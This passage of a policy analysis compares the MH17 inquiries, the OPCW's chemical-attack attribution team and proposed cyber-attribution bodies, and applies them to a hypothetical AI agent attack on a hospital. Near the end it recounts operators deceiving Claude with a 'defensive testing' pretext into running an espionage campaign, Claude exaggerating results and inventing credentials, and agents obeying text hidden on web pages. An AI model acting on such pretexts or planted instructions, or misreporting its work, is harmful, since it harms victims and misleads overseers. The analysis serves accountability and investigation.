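On 29 July 2015, eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to create an international criminal tribunal for MH17. Three abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution. Dube calls the attempt "an aborted take off" in *The Statute of the International Criminal Tribunal for Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17*. The Netherlands prosecuted four men in its own courts instead.

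In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder in their absence and sentenced them to life in prison. They had helped bring the launcher to the field, though they had not fired the missile. The court acquitted the fourth defendant, a Russian and the only one to send lawyers. It thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military plane, much as Rozhestvensky had mistaken the trawlers for torpedo boats. The mistake did not excuse the defendants, because they were not lawful combatants and had no right to shoot down any aircraft.

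The Joint Investigation Team suspended its work in February 2023. It reported strong indications that President Putin had approved the supply of the missile system, but said it did not have enough evidence to prosecute anyone else. After more than eight years it had not identified the crew or established who ordered them to fire.

In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, decided that Russia itself had broken the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between states. In July the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths. The judges did not need to decide exactly who had fired, because they found Russia responsible for the separatists' actions as well as those of its own soldiers.

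| | Dogger Bank commission | Dutch Safety Board | Joint Investigation Team and Dutch court | ICAO Council and European Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Russia take part? | Yes, under naval pressure | Yes | No | At first, then it stopped |
| Who decided? | Five admirals, one of them Russian | A Dutch agency, with foreign experts | Dutch judges, on evidence from a team that included Ukraine | Government delegates (ICAO); judges (European Court) |
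| What could they decide? | Facts, responsibility and blame | Causes | The guilt of individuals | Breaches of a treaty by a state |
| Time to a result | 4 months | 15 months | 8 years and 4 months | Almost 11 years |
| Russia's response | Paid compensation | Disputed the findings | Rejected the verdict | Rejected both rulings |

### Russia's objections

Russia's most reasonable complaint is that Ukraine had a seat on the criminal investigation team and Russia did not. Ukraine's army also had Buk missiles, which made Ukraine a possible suspect, yet its officials helped gather the evidence and its security service supplied many of the intercepted calls. The usual answer is that Dutch judges, not Ukrainian investigators, decided the case, and that they could compare the calls with phone-mast records, photographs and videos of the launcher on the road. The acquittal also suggests that the judges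 did not accept everything the prosecutors presented. Still, the Dogger Bank commission had a better arrangement, because Britain and Russia both had seats but were outnumbered by members from other countries.

Russia also objected to the proposed tribunal. Its UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, criticised the tribunal's size and rules that might let intelligence agencies keep evidence from defendants. Scoop's commentator added that a criminal tribunal presumes a crime, although the investigators had not yet ruled out error or incompetence. Some of these objections have merit. The United States said it had seen the launch by satellite but never published the images. *Ten Years on from the Downing of Flight MH17*, which praises the joint team, also considers the tribunal unwarranted. But these are objections to one kind of court, and Russia also rejected the Dutch trial.

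Russia's rival accounts of the crash are weaker. Russian officials first suggested that a Ukrainian fighter had been near the airliner. In 2015 the Buk's manufacturer, a Russian state company, said instead that a Buk missile had been fired from near Zaroshchenske, which it described as held by Ukraine. The joint team found that the missile had not been launched there and that separatists had controlled the area. In 2018 the Russian defence ministry produced records showing that the missile had gone to a Soviet unit in Ukraine in 1986. Even if the records are genuine, they do not show who had the missile 28 years later.

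After the ICAO decision, the Kremlin said that Russia had not taken part in the investigation and would not accept biased conclusions. But Russia had taken part in the Safety Board's work. It quit talks with the Netherlands and Australia about its responsibility in 2020, and it could argue its case before ICAO until it withdrew in June 2024. It appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025. A state that withdraws from proceedings has weak grounds for complaining that it was not heard, though the resulting rulings are also unlikely to persuade it.

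### Would the 1905 model have worked for MH17?

Lemnitzer (2016) argues in *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident* that a commission like the one of 1905 would have met every objection Russia made to the tribunal. The Conversation describes a version in which Russia and Malaysia might each appoint a judge, but judges from uninvolved countries would hold a majority, and all parties would agree on the procedure.

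This may be right about the objections Russia stated, but the circumstances of 1904 were unusually favorable. Everyone agreed that Russian ships had fired. The dispute was about why, and both sides could accept that it was an honest mistake. After MH17, Russia denied that its missile was involved, so even a mildly worded report would have shown that Russia had been lying for months. Britain could also threaten to stop the Baltic Fleet, and nobody in 2015 had a comparable way to press Russia to join. States have seldom tried the model since Dogger Bank. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry* lists only five such commissions it has administered since 1899.

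The comparison also complicates the case for separating fact-finding from blame. Russia accepted the result of the Dogger Bank commission, which combined the two, but not that of the Safety Board, which separated them. In 1904 Russia probably cared about the consequences. The commission could name the admiral but not punish him, and Russia had already promised compensation. A government deciding whether to join an inquiry may care more about a limit on punishment than a ban on assigning blame.

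### Which model suits an AI incident?

Suppose the hospital in C has been attacked and the government of A says it gave no order. If A admits that the agent came from one of its companies, the case resembles the Dogger Bank. Both sides agree on whose system did the damage but disagree about why, and A can accept one explanation, a badly contained test, without confessing to an attack. This case would be well suited to a commission of one expert from A, one from C and three from other countries. The Dogger Bank admirals knew how a lookout might mistake a ship at night, and the AI experts should likewise be people who have tested agents themselves.

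They should report in two stages. A technical report, due within a few weeks, would cover what the agent did, what instructions it had and how it got out. A second report would cover responsibility, including when A's officials learned of the attack and what they did next. If the two were released together, an argument about blame could delay technical facts that other hospitals need to protect themselves.

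The commissioners could report that they had found no sign of an order from anyone in A's government, but they could not prove that nobody gave one. Their finding would be stronger evidence if C's expert helped to choose the records, and weaker if A could withhold whatever it liked, as Russia could in 1905. A's willingness to join would not prove much either, since Russia joined in 1904 while giving a false account of events and with a British fleet nearby.

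Britain insisted that Russia leave witnesses at Vigo before the fleet sailed out of reach. Evidence about an AI agent can disappear even faster. The equivalent would be for A's developer to keep an exact copy of the model and its logs, and to make the staff who ran the test available, before it retrains the system or closes the project. A should be able to promise this on the first day.

If A denies that the agent came from its territory, the case looks more like MH17, and C may have to investigate with whichever countries will help. The MH17 investigators could collect wreckage, intercepted calls and bystanders' photographs of a launcher on a public road. C's coalition would have less to start with, because much of the evidence about an agent is on its developer's servers. The coalition might still identify the model, but it could hardly clear A of giving an order, so if A were innocent,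 it would hurt itself by refusing to take part.

Either way, C and A would lose time if they had to design the inquiry after the attack. Britain and Russia took four weeks to agree on the terms of theirs, even though the alternative was war. Governments could agree in advance on the number of experts, how to choose them and a minimum list of records, and leave only the choice of individual experts for later. They could also give the work to a permanent body that has the power to name culprits and doesn't need the accused state's agreement each time.

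## The chemical-weapons Investigation and Identification Team

Since 2019, the Investigation and Identification Team, a small group in The Hague, has investigated who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. It is part of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The Syrian government kept the team out of the country for more than five years but could not stop it from publishing its findings.

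### How the OPCW came to name culprits

At first, inspectors in Syria could only say whether someone had used a chemical weapon. After an attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, a UN mission found "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin, according to Al-Bab's *Quick guide to chemical weapons investigations in Syria*. The mission had no mandate to say who had fired them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention weeks later, under a deal between the United States and Russia, and gave up the chemical weapons it declared. When reports of chlorine attacks began in 2014, the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which also had no mandate to say who was responsible.

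The limit had advantages. A laboratory can usually identify a substance, and an accused government has less reason to refuse to take part, as with the accident inquiry into MH17. Governments also kept the power to decide whom to punish. But the mission kept confirming attacks for which nobody was held accountable.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the people, groups or governments involved in chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted for it and for its renewal in 2016. The mechanism named a culprit in only four of its first nine cases. It found Syrian forces responsible for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one mustard gas attack, according to TRT World's *Sarin used in April attack in Syria, says chemical weapons watchdog*.

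Sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. On 24 October, Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate, arguing that the Council should first read its report on the attack. Two days later, the mechanism blamed Syria. Russia rejected the report and vetoed two more extensions in November, which closed the mechanism. Russia complained that investigators had not visited the town and had relied on samples from rebel territory. Both complaints were accurate, largely because it was dangerous to go there. The mechanism needed regular renewal by the Council, where Russia, Syria's main ally, had a veto, so it was unlikely to survive long after accusing Syria of a major attack.

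### The vote of June 2018

Britain took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. The treaty lets the conference of all its members decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. On 27 June 2018, 82 states voted for the British proposal and 24 voted against it. The United States and the European Union backed it, and Russia, Iran and Syria opposed it, according to Morning Star. The 82 states cast 77% of the votes but made up only about 42% of the OPCW's 193 members.

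The decision required OPCW staff to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission had found had certainly or probably happened and on which the joint mechanism had not reported. The Investigation and Identification Team began this work in June 2019. It may name anyone directly or indirectly involved, from an individual to a government, but it cannot convict anyone or formally rule that a state has broken the treaty. Its findings go to the OPCW's member governments and the UN, and its evidence goes to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors.

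Russia objected that the treaty gives the OPCW no power to assign blame, that members would have to amend it first, and that such judgments belong to the Security Council. In the team's first report, the OPCW (2020) replies that the conference may decide any matter related to the treaty and that staff must carry out the tasks it gives them. The treaty's rules on investigating alleged use also call for inspectors to report anything that might identify a weapon's origin. This last argument offers only limited support, because tracing a bomb to a factory does not establish which brigade dropped it. The conference's general power is a stronger answer, especially since the team leaves member states to judge compliance.

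Syria had accepted the two-thirds rule when it joined in 2013, so the OPCW did not need its agreement to this particular inquiry the way Britain had needed Russia's in 1904.

### How an investigation works

The OPCW (2026) describes the team's method most fully in its report on Kafr Zeita, a rebel-held town where chlorine injured 35 people on the evening of 1 October 2016.

The team first chooses which attacks to investigate, based on their severity, the amount of reliable information available and the chemical used. These criteria favour cases that investigators can solve. The team has named a culprit in every report it has published, but it might not be able to do so for an attack picked at random.

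The team then writes down rival explanations. At Kafr Zeita, an aircraft might have dropped a chlorine cylinder, or attackers might have delivered the gas from the ground. Someone might have released a real chemical and planted a used cylinder to blame the government, or planted an empty cylinder and filmed people pretending to be ill. For each explanation, the team also asked whether commanders had organised the act or a "rogue" unit had acted alone.

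Investigators assessed 53 witness statements, some of which the Fact-Finding Mission had taken years earlier. Twenty people who had seen or heard the attack described a helicopter, not a plane. Some witnesses were spotters, who tracked aircraft and warned people in their path. The team did not pay for help, and it avoided contacting people if doing so might endanger them. Many witnesses lived among enemies of the government and might have wanted to blame it, so the team had to rely heavily on physical evidence.

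The cylinder had been in OPCW storage since April 2017, six months after the attack. In October 2024 the team took 12 samples from it. Most went to two OPCW-designated laboratories, which worked separately, and a national forensic laboratory also examined the broken brass valve. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show that the break in the valve was red-brown. In experiments, chlorine gas turned yellow brass that colour by drawing out its zinc, while bleach turned it black-green. Photographs from a later attack show a crust covering the colour within two weeks. The cylinder had therefore released its chlorine shortly before it was photographed, and no one had reported another such attack nearby in that period. The team concluded that nobody had planted a cylinder from an earlier attack.

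Custody is harder to establish when local people collect the evidence. A bomb fragment from attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 reached the OPCW eleven months later. The team reconstructed where it had been from videos whose location it had checked and from interviews about how people had collected the fragment and handed it over. It set aside a second fragment because it could not fully reconstruct where that one had been and was unsure where the metal came from.

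The damage to the Kafr Zeita cylinder suggested that it had hit rocky ground at about 120 metres per second, and nothing nearby was tall enough for it to have reached that speed by falling. An expert ran more than 40,000 simulated drops. The results fitted a helicopter flying above 550 metres or an unusually slow plane below 150 metres. The team rejected the plane because the witnesses had described a helicopter and because the crude metal cradle around the cylinder would probably not have held under a wing.

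The team also based an argument on the design of the cradle, which nobody had recorded before this attack and which later became standard in attacks the team blamed on the government. Anyone staging an attack to frame the government would more likely have copied a design it was already known to use. The argument is good, but it depends on the team's findings about the later attacks, so it will not convince a critic who thinks rebels staged those too.

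### Where the aircraft came from

At Ltamenah, the team had flight data showing that a Syrian Su-22 jet left Shayrat airbase between 5:30 and 5:45 on the morning of 24 March 2017. Sarin hit the town at about 6:00. Only the Syrian air force flew that type of jet in the area.

For Kafr Zeita, the team had no record of the flight, so it tried to identify the helicopter's base by elimination. It looked at 13 airbases within a helicopter's range and ruled out seven. Rebels, who had no aircraft, held six of these, and the seventh was too close to the front line. Satellite images showed helicopters of the right type at only four of the remaining six, and witnesses, including spotters, pointed to one of those four, Hama.

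In September 2025 Syria's new government gave the team flight records from Hama for the day of the attack, and they list no matching flight. Experts told the team that the air force might well have left a secret chemical mission out of its records. That is plausible, but the missing entry should still slightly lower confidence that a helicopter from Hama was responsible. If the air force left out 60% of such missions (an invented figure), someone who was 90% sure before seeing the records should be about 84% sure afterwards.

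Russia also flew this type of helicopter in Syria and shared control of the airspace over Kafr Zeita. The team says it found no information that anyone but the Syrian air force had operated this one. That is weaker than evidence that Russia did not operate it, so some risk of blaming the wrong state remains. But several other attacks used cylinders of the same design, which makes it more likely that the Syrian air force operated the helicopter.

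The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", meaning enough reliable information for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that someone was involved. The OPCW compares this with what the International Criminal Court needs to issue an arrest warrant. A criminal court, such as the Dutch one that tried the MH17 suspects, needs stronger proof to convict. The team's standard may be enough for sanctions or a formal demand for answers, but it is low for a military strike.

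### Matching sarin to a stockpile

Sarin reveals more about its maker than chlorine does. The last step of the Syrian process combines a chemical called DF with isopropanol, a common alcohol. The reaction also produces a corrosive acid, so Syrian chemists added hexamine to absorb it. The team describes a Syrian bomb, the M4000, with DF in the front compartment and the alcohol and hexamine in the rear. A paddle mixed the contents before crews loaded the bomb onto a plane.

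DF contains small impurities that depend on how its maker produced it. Some survive the final reaction or leave traces of their own, and these can remain in soil or on metal after the sarin has broken down. The OPCW had data on Syria's DF because Syria had handed over its declared stockpile in 2014. The joint mechanism compared this DF with samples from Khan Shaykhun and found the same unusual marker chemicals in both. The identification team later used the comparison for the two sarin attacks on Ltamenah.

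A match is stronger evidence when the impurities are rarer. If several producers used the same method and raw materials, a match would do little to show which of them made the sarin. Even if it identified the producer, it would not show who used the sarin, because the user might have stolen it. At Ltamenah, the flight data and the bomb fragment, which fitted the nose of an M4000, helped to identify the user.

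Investigators cannot match chlorine in this way, because people all over the world buy it to treat water. Markings on the Kafr Zeita cylinder show that it was made in 2001 to hold chlorine. The OPCW (2026) later corrected the report to add a caution that such cylinders are meant for multiple uses.

### Five reports

The team had published five reports by January 2026.

| Attack | Chemical | Date of report | Culprit named | Years from attack to finding |
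|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | April 2020 | Syrian air force | 3.0 |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | April 2021 | Syrian air force | 3.2 |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | January 2023 | Syrian air force | 4.8 |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | February 2024 | Islamic State | 8.5 |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | January 2026 | Syrian air force | 9.3 |

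Much of the delay came before the team started. The Fact-Finding Mission took more than five years to report that someone had used chlorine as a weapon at Kafr Zeita. Another two years passed before the team opened its inquiry, which took 22 months. Its inquiry into Ltamenah took about nine months, and its inquiry into Douma took about two years.

The first report was also the first time OPCW staff had formally charged a member state with using chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Western governments pressed the other members to condemn Syria, and in April 2021, nine days after the second report, the conference suspended Syria's right to vote.

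The reports seem to have changed few governments' minds about who was guilty. The United States, Britain and France had blamed Damascus long before. Syria dismissed the Saraqib finding as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*, and Russia rejected the team's work altogether. The findings did, however, give the OPCW's members a formal basis for acting against Syria.

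### Marea

In September 2015, an attack with sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs, hit Marea, a rebel-held town north of Aleppo. Modern Diplomacy's *OPCW identifies ISIL as perpetrators of 2015 chemical attack in Syria* (2024) reports that the team concluded only Islamic State had the means, motive and capability to carry it out. The finding cleared the Syrian government, which was still refusing to cooperate. The team's decision to include Marea suggests that it was not only trying to build a case against Damascus.

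But Marea was an easy test of independence. The joint mechanism had already blamed Islamic State for a mustard attack that hit the same town eleven days before, and no OPCW member was going to defend the group. The team has not yet cleared Syria of an attack that Western governments had publicly blamed on it, which would be stronger evidence of independence.

The team could make the Marea finding because its mandate covers armed groups as well as governments. An AI body would need a similarly broad mandate to name a criminal group or a company.

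### Syria after Assad

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later the head of the OPCW took an investigator to Damascus, the first team member to enter the country. Others followed in June and September 2025, and on the second trip Syrian officials handed over documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations. Security and logistical problems kept investigators from reaching Kafr Zeita, where experts had advised them that little would be left to find.

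The new government has since revealed more of the old programme. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, describes the weapons as previously undeclared. The old government therefore did not tell the OPCW everything in 2013. This makes its denials less credible but does not prove who carried out any particular attack.

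In October 2026 Syria gave the OPCW about 100,000 documents on its old chemical weapons programme (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). Investigators rarely get such a chance to check their past findings. Orders, fuel records or lists of loaded munitions could confirm or contradict what the team concluded from outside. The new government has reasons to blame the old one, so the team will have to look for forgeries and missing files.

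### The dispute over Douma

The team's most disputed case is Douma, near Damascus. The OPCW (2023) concluded that at least one Syrian helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings there on 7 April 2018, killing 43 people.

The dispute over the Douma case began before the team had looked at it. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later a leak revealed an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson thought the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. WikiLeaks then published an email in which another inspector, Brendan Whelan, protested that a draft of the mission's report misrepresented its evidence.

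TRANSCEND Media Service's *'Highly Protected'*, which sides with the critics, adds that inspectors consulted toxicologists in Germany in June 2018, who ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. The article says the mission's final report left the meeting out of its timeline, and that the OPCW has never rebutted the toxicologists' assessment or explained the omission.

The OPCW commissioned an inquiry into the leaks, and it reported in February 2020. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general, said that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and that Whelan had left before the mission did much of its work. Henderson disputes this account of his role. Arias stood by the mission's conclusion, but his reply mostly discussed the critics themselves rather than whether they were right.

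The identification team gave a fuller answer in 2023. It commissioned new work on the cylinders and the damaged buildings, which supported the view that the cylinders were dropped from the air. It also consulted a different toxicologist, who found the symptoms broadly consistent with chlorine. Chlorine can kill within minutes when a large cylinder empties into a closed building, so rapid deaths do not rule it out. Still, the OPCW would have been more convincing if it had published the 2018 opinion alongside the later one and explained why it preferred the later one. The Dogger Bank commission published its Russian member's disagreement, and doing so did the commission little harm.

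Russia says that rescue workers staged the Douma attack. In April 2018 it brought Douma residents to The Hague to deny that there had been any gas, and in January 2020 it arranged for Henderson to address an informal meeting of Security Council members by video. Russia had an interest in the outcome because its forces were fighting alongside the Syrian army, but that does not make the leaked assessments wrong. Still, anyone who thinks that rescuers staged the attack must also explain how 43 people died. The leaks also have no bearing on the team's findings in the other four cases.

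### What would work for an AI attack

An AI version of the team would lack a parent treaty. Almost every state has promised never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so the team only has to find out who carried out an attack, not argue that it was wrong. No treaty bans releasing an AI agent in another country's hospital. States would have to create the body from scratch, and those with the most to hide could stay out. The 2018 vote suggests that governments could instead start with something narrow, such as a treaty on reporting AI accidents, and include a rule that lets two-thirds of the members add new tasks later. But governments that remember the vote may refuse to accept such a rule.

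Investigators of an AI attack would also have no declared stockpile to compare their evidence with. Developers could give them reference copies of their models, or records of how the models behave, but a match would identify only the model, much as finding a chlorine cylinder doesn't show who used it. The team got further in the chlorine cases because only one side in the fighting had aircraft. The investigators of the hospital attack in C would need evidence that narrowed the suspects in the same way, such as signs that the agent ran on a model its developer had never released. If the agent ran on a commercial model and rented servers, they might never find such evidence.

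The chemical weapons treaty obliges members to cooperate with the OPCW, but Syria ignored that duty for years. The team cannot force anyone to hand over evidence. It worked without Syria's help because much of the evidence was outside the government's control. Rebels kept the cylinder, spotters tracked aircraft and commercial satellites photographed the airbases. In an AI case, most of the evidence would be on the developer's servers, so a body without legal power over companies would depend on the companies' governments to preserve it.

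The team's reasoning about orders would be of little help with AI agents. At Ltamenah, it concluded that attacks of such strategic importance would only happen on orders from the highest level of the military, though it could not trace those orders. At Kafr Zeita, it learned that the high command had let field commanders decide when to use chlorine, and it found no sign of a rogue unit. People had to load the helicopter and push the cylinder out, so it was reasonable to assume that someone had given an order. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that this assumption does not hold for AI agents.

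The OPCW also considers what a government did after an attack, because a state can break the treaty by failing to investigate or punish an attack on its territory. The team had no information that Syria had ever investigated the Ltamenah attacks. This test suits AI better. If A's government seizes the developer's records, questions its staff and publishes what it finds, it is acting as an innocent government would. A guilty government could stage all this, but its own investigators might find the truth.

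Time is the hardest problem. The United States bombed Shayrat airbase three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. It struck Syria again, with Britain and France, a week after the attack on Douma, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site and almost five years before the team named a culprit. Even the nine months the team spent on Ltamenah would be far too long for C's cabinet. A standing AI team could avoid the years of delay the OPCW caused by making one group confirm an attack before another could investigate who was responsible. It could also rule out possibilities as it went, much as the Kafr Zeita investigators ruled out airbases, and tell C each time. Learning in the first week that the servers in B had only relayed the attack might be enough to stop C from retaliating against B.

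## Proposals for a shared body to attribute cyber and AI attacks

No equivalent of the OPCW's investigation team exists for computer attacks, although researchers and companies have been designing one since 2014. Anyone proposing a way to investigate AI incidents can learn a lot from those designs and from the reasons nobody built them.

For now, private companies attribute most cyber attacks. In *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues examined 82 state-sponsored cyber incidents from 2016 to early 2018. Only security companies, news media and other private actors named the culprit in 48 of them, only governments did in 15, and both did in 7. Nobody named a culprit in the other 12. The companies don't share a method or a vocabulary. For example, CrowdStrike uses the name Fancy Bear for a hacking group that some researchers link to Russian military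 intelligence, while Microsoft calls it Strontium and the security company FireEye calls it APT28.

### Four designs

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published the earliest of these designs after a NATO workshop in Stockholm. *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, by Healey, Mallery and colleagues, proposed a council of states to attribute attacks and settle the disputes that followed. Two years later, Microsoft's *Enabling progress on cybersecurity norms* outlined a body of government and private experts, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

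Microsoft then paid for a RAND study, *Stateless Attribution*, which proposed a body without governments. Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) feared that governments would rely on intelligence they could not show, bend findings to suit themselves and steer investigators away from their own operations. A student team at the University of Washington estimated the cost of a similar body in *Cyberattack Attribution* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017).

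| | Healey and colleagues | Microsoft | Davis and colleagues | Collins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, including all five permanent Security Council members | 20 to 40 experts from companies and universities | Companies, with outside experts |
| Attacks covered | Those that legally amount to armed conflict | Significant ones, such as attacks on critical infrastructure | Major ones, if the victim asks | Major state-sponsored ones |
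| Evidence | Includes private companies' data | Attackers' methods and technical traces | The victim's records, plus whatever others volunteer | Contributions from companies, governments and the public |
| Test for naming a culprit | Consensus | Peer review, with no fixed standard of proof | Consensus if possible, with a stated level of confidence | A supermajority of company representatives |
| Money | Presumably member states | Not specified | Charities first, or technology and telecoms companies | $40 million in the first year, then $30 million a year, from member companies |

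If the Atlantic Council's proposed body had existed in 2026, its threshold would have excluded both the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins. Its consensus rule could also let a guilty member block a finding against itself. Microsoft moved towards RAND's position in a later paper, *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, which proposed a non-governmental body with no government veto.

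RAND's design is the most detailed. Only a victim could bring a case, partly because investigators need access to the victim's network. A minority of members could vote to accept a case, as four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can. Members would analyse the evidence separately, which would let competing companies keep their methods private. They would give less weight to traces that are easy to fake. If they disagreed, they would publish majority and minority opinions. The accused could respond before publication.

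In the Washington students' design, experts would investigate an attack, and company representatives would then vote on whether to name a state as responsible. This is a weakness because some of their companies might have large sales in that state.

### Why nobody built one

Governments did not want to give up the decision to name an attacker. Microsoft's *Growing consensus on the need for an international treaty* acknowledged in 2017 that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had focused on each state's ability to make its own determinations. The UK government has told the UN that states will want to decide for themselves whether to publish an attribution, partly on diplomatic grounds. People expect a government to respond once it has named a culprit, so a public finding by someone else could pressure it to respond when it would rather not.

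Leaving governments out avoids that problem, but Davis and colleagues admit that some cases need secret intelligence, and their consortium would have to say so and stop investigating those cases. Including companies from rival countries has also become harder. Their list of possible members included CrowdStrike and Microsoft alongside Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei and ZTE. The United States has since banned sales of Kaspersky's software and tightened its restrictions on Huawei.

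No one had a strong reason to pay for a shared attribution body either. Grindal and colleagues ask whether a country would finance an organisation that might expose its own spies, and why security companies would join unpaid when they sell the same expertise. Companies also gain publicity by being the first to name a culprit.

*The Digital Geneva Convention* (2019), a legal critique, argues that Microsoft overlooked existing international mechanisms. States could take a cyber dispute to the International Court of Justice or set up a commission like the one of 1905, but both generally require the accused state's consent, and neither has forensic staff ready to start the same day.

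The UN has not created a shared body to attribute attacks. Its permanent forum on cyber security, which takes over from a temporary working group in 2026, decides by consensus and has no investigators. Russia wants a binding treaty, which Lawfare considered extremely unlikely to advance under the consensus rule. An existing UN norm asks states to consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard attribution is, but it is not legally binding, and a government can still accuse another without showing its evidence to anyone. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests ways to follow the norm without escalating a dispute, starting with better technical capacity.

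### An AI company names a state

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

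The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80–90% of the work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data. People stepped in at a few points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to breaking in.

Anthropic described the stages of the attack but published no network addresses, malware samples or account details. It also did not explain how it connected the operators to the Chinese state. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the report, objected to accusations made without evidence and said China opposed hacking.

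Security researchers outside China similarly complained that, without technical details, other organisations could not search their own networks for the group and nobody could check Anthropic's conclusion. Some critics also doubted that Claude had worked as independently as the company claimed. Anthropic had to correct a statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands in total, often several per second. Anthropic itself had reported that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented login details.

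Doubts about how independently Claude acted have little bearing on who was using it. The missing evidence matters more because Anthropic was not neutral. It supported limits on chip exports to China and had tightened its ban on Chinese-owned customers two months earlier. Its attribution may well have been right, and unlike the victims, Anthropic could read the operators' instructions to Claude. Those instructions could show that someone ordered the intrusions, but would be much less likely to show who employed that person. A shared body could have read the evidence in confidence and said whether it supported "Chinese", "state-sponsored" or both.

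### Proposals for AI incidents

Some proposals are modeled on accident investigation, as in aviation, rather than on accusation. Grindal and colleagues mention a proposal to investigate cyber incidents roughly as the United States investigates plane crashes. In 2022 the American government created a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government agencies and private companies. In 2024 the board found that avoidable mistakes by Microsoft had helped Chinese hackers read American officials' email. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies.

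The board could criticise a powerful company but could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and the government could end its work mid-case. An AI board would need legal powers and fixed terms for its members. It could then carry out the independent investigations METR called for after the Hugging Face attack, without waiting for a developer's invitation.

Investigators also need evidence, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep records of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. How long companies keep these records also matters. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare break-in, and a developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would already have lost those from the break-in.

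*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for individual copies of an AI agent. An investigator needs to know which copy was involved, and the model's name doesn't identify it, just as "Boeing 747" doesn't identify a particular plane. If the operator registered the copy, its identifier could lead the investigator to the right logs and a person to call.

Other proposals rely on records from computing hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records to help governments oversee the companies' largest AI customers. Shavit (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors can later check how its developer trained it. Both proposals mainly concern the huge computing projects that train new models. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers may need only a few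 rented machines, which would fall far below any sensible reporting threshold.

National AI security institutes could supply the technical staff. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test models before release, and could keep reference results that help identify a model from its behaviour. But they would be poor judges of disputes between rival states. The American center published an unfavourable evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept the center as neutral.

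### What each record can show

Cyber investigators often distinguish between the machine behind an attack, the person operating it and the party ultimately responsible. Grindal and colleagues credit this division to the researcher Herbert Lin. If an AI agent carried out the attack, investigators also face the question of which model it ran on.

| Question | Useful records | How a culprit could mislead investigators |
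|---|---|---|
| Which model? | The developer's usage logs; the agent's habits compared with those of known models | Train one model to imitate another |
| Whose account? | Payments, sign-ins and identity checks | Use a stolen card or someone else's account |
| Which computers? | Network addresses, cloud rental records and chip identifiers | Work through hacked machines in another country |
| Whose instructions? | The agent's task, later messages and human approvals | Write down a harmless task and give the real order by word of mouth |

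Investigators could answer the first three questions with certainty and still not know whether anyone ordered the attack, because a spy, a criminal and a careless tester could all leave the same records.

Only the agent's instructions show whether someone ordered the intrusion. If someone told it to copy the hospital's patient records, the intrusion was deliberate. If someone told it to attack a practice network and it entered a real one instead, that suggests an accident. Approvals also matter, because a person who saw the hospital's name on the screen and let the agent continue cannot call the intrusion entirely accidental.

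Tracing instructions is harder when agents give them to each other, as hundreds did in July 2026. Investigators have to follow the messages back to a person, but may find that the agent obeyed text a stranger had hidden on a web page. Even if the messages lead to a named employee, he may have been following spoken instructions from his manager. To find that out, investigators need witnesses, contracts and payroll records, much as they would in a case without AI.

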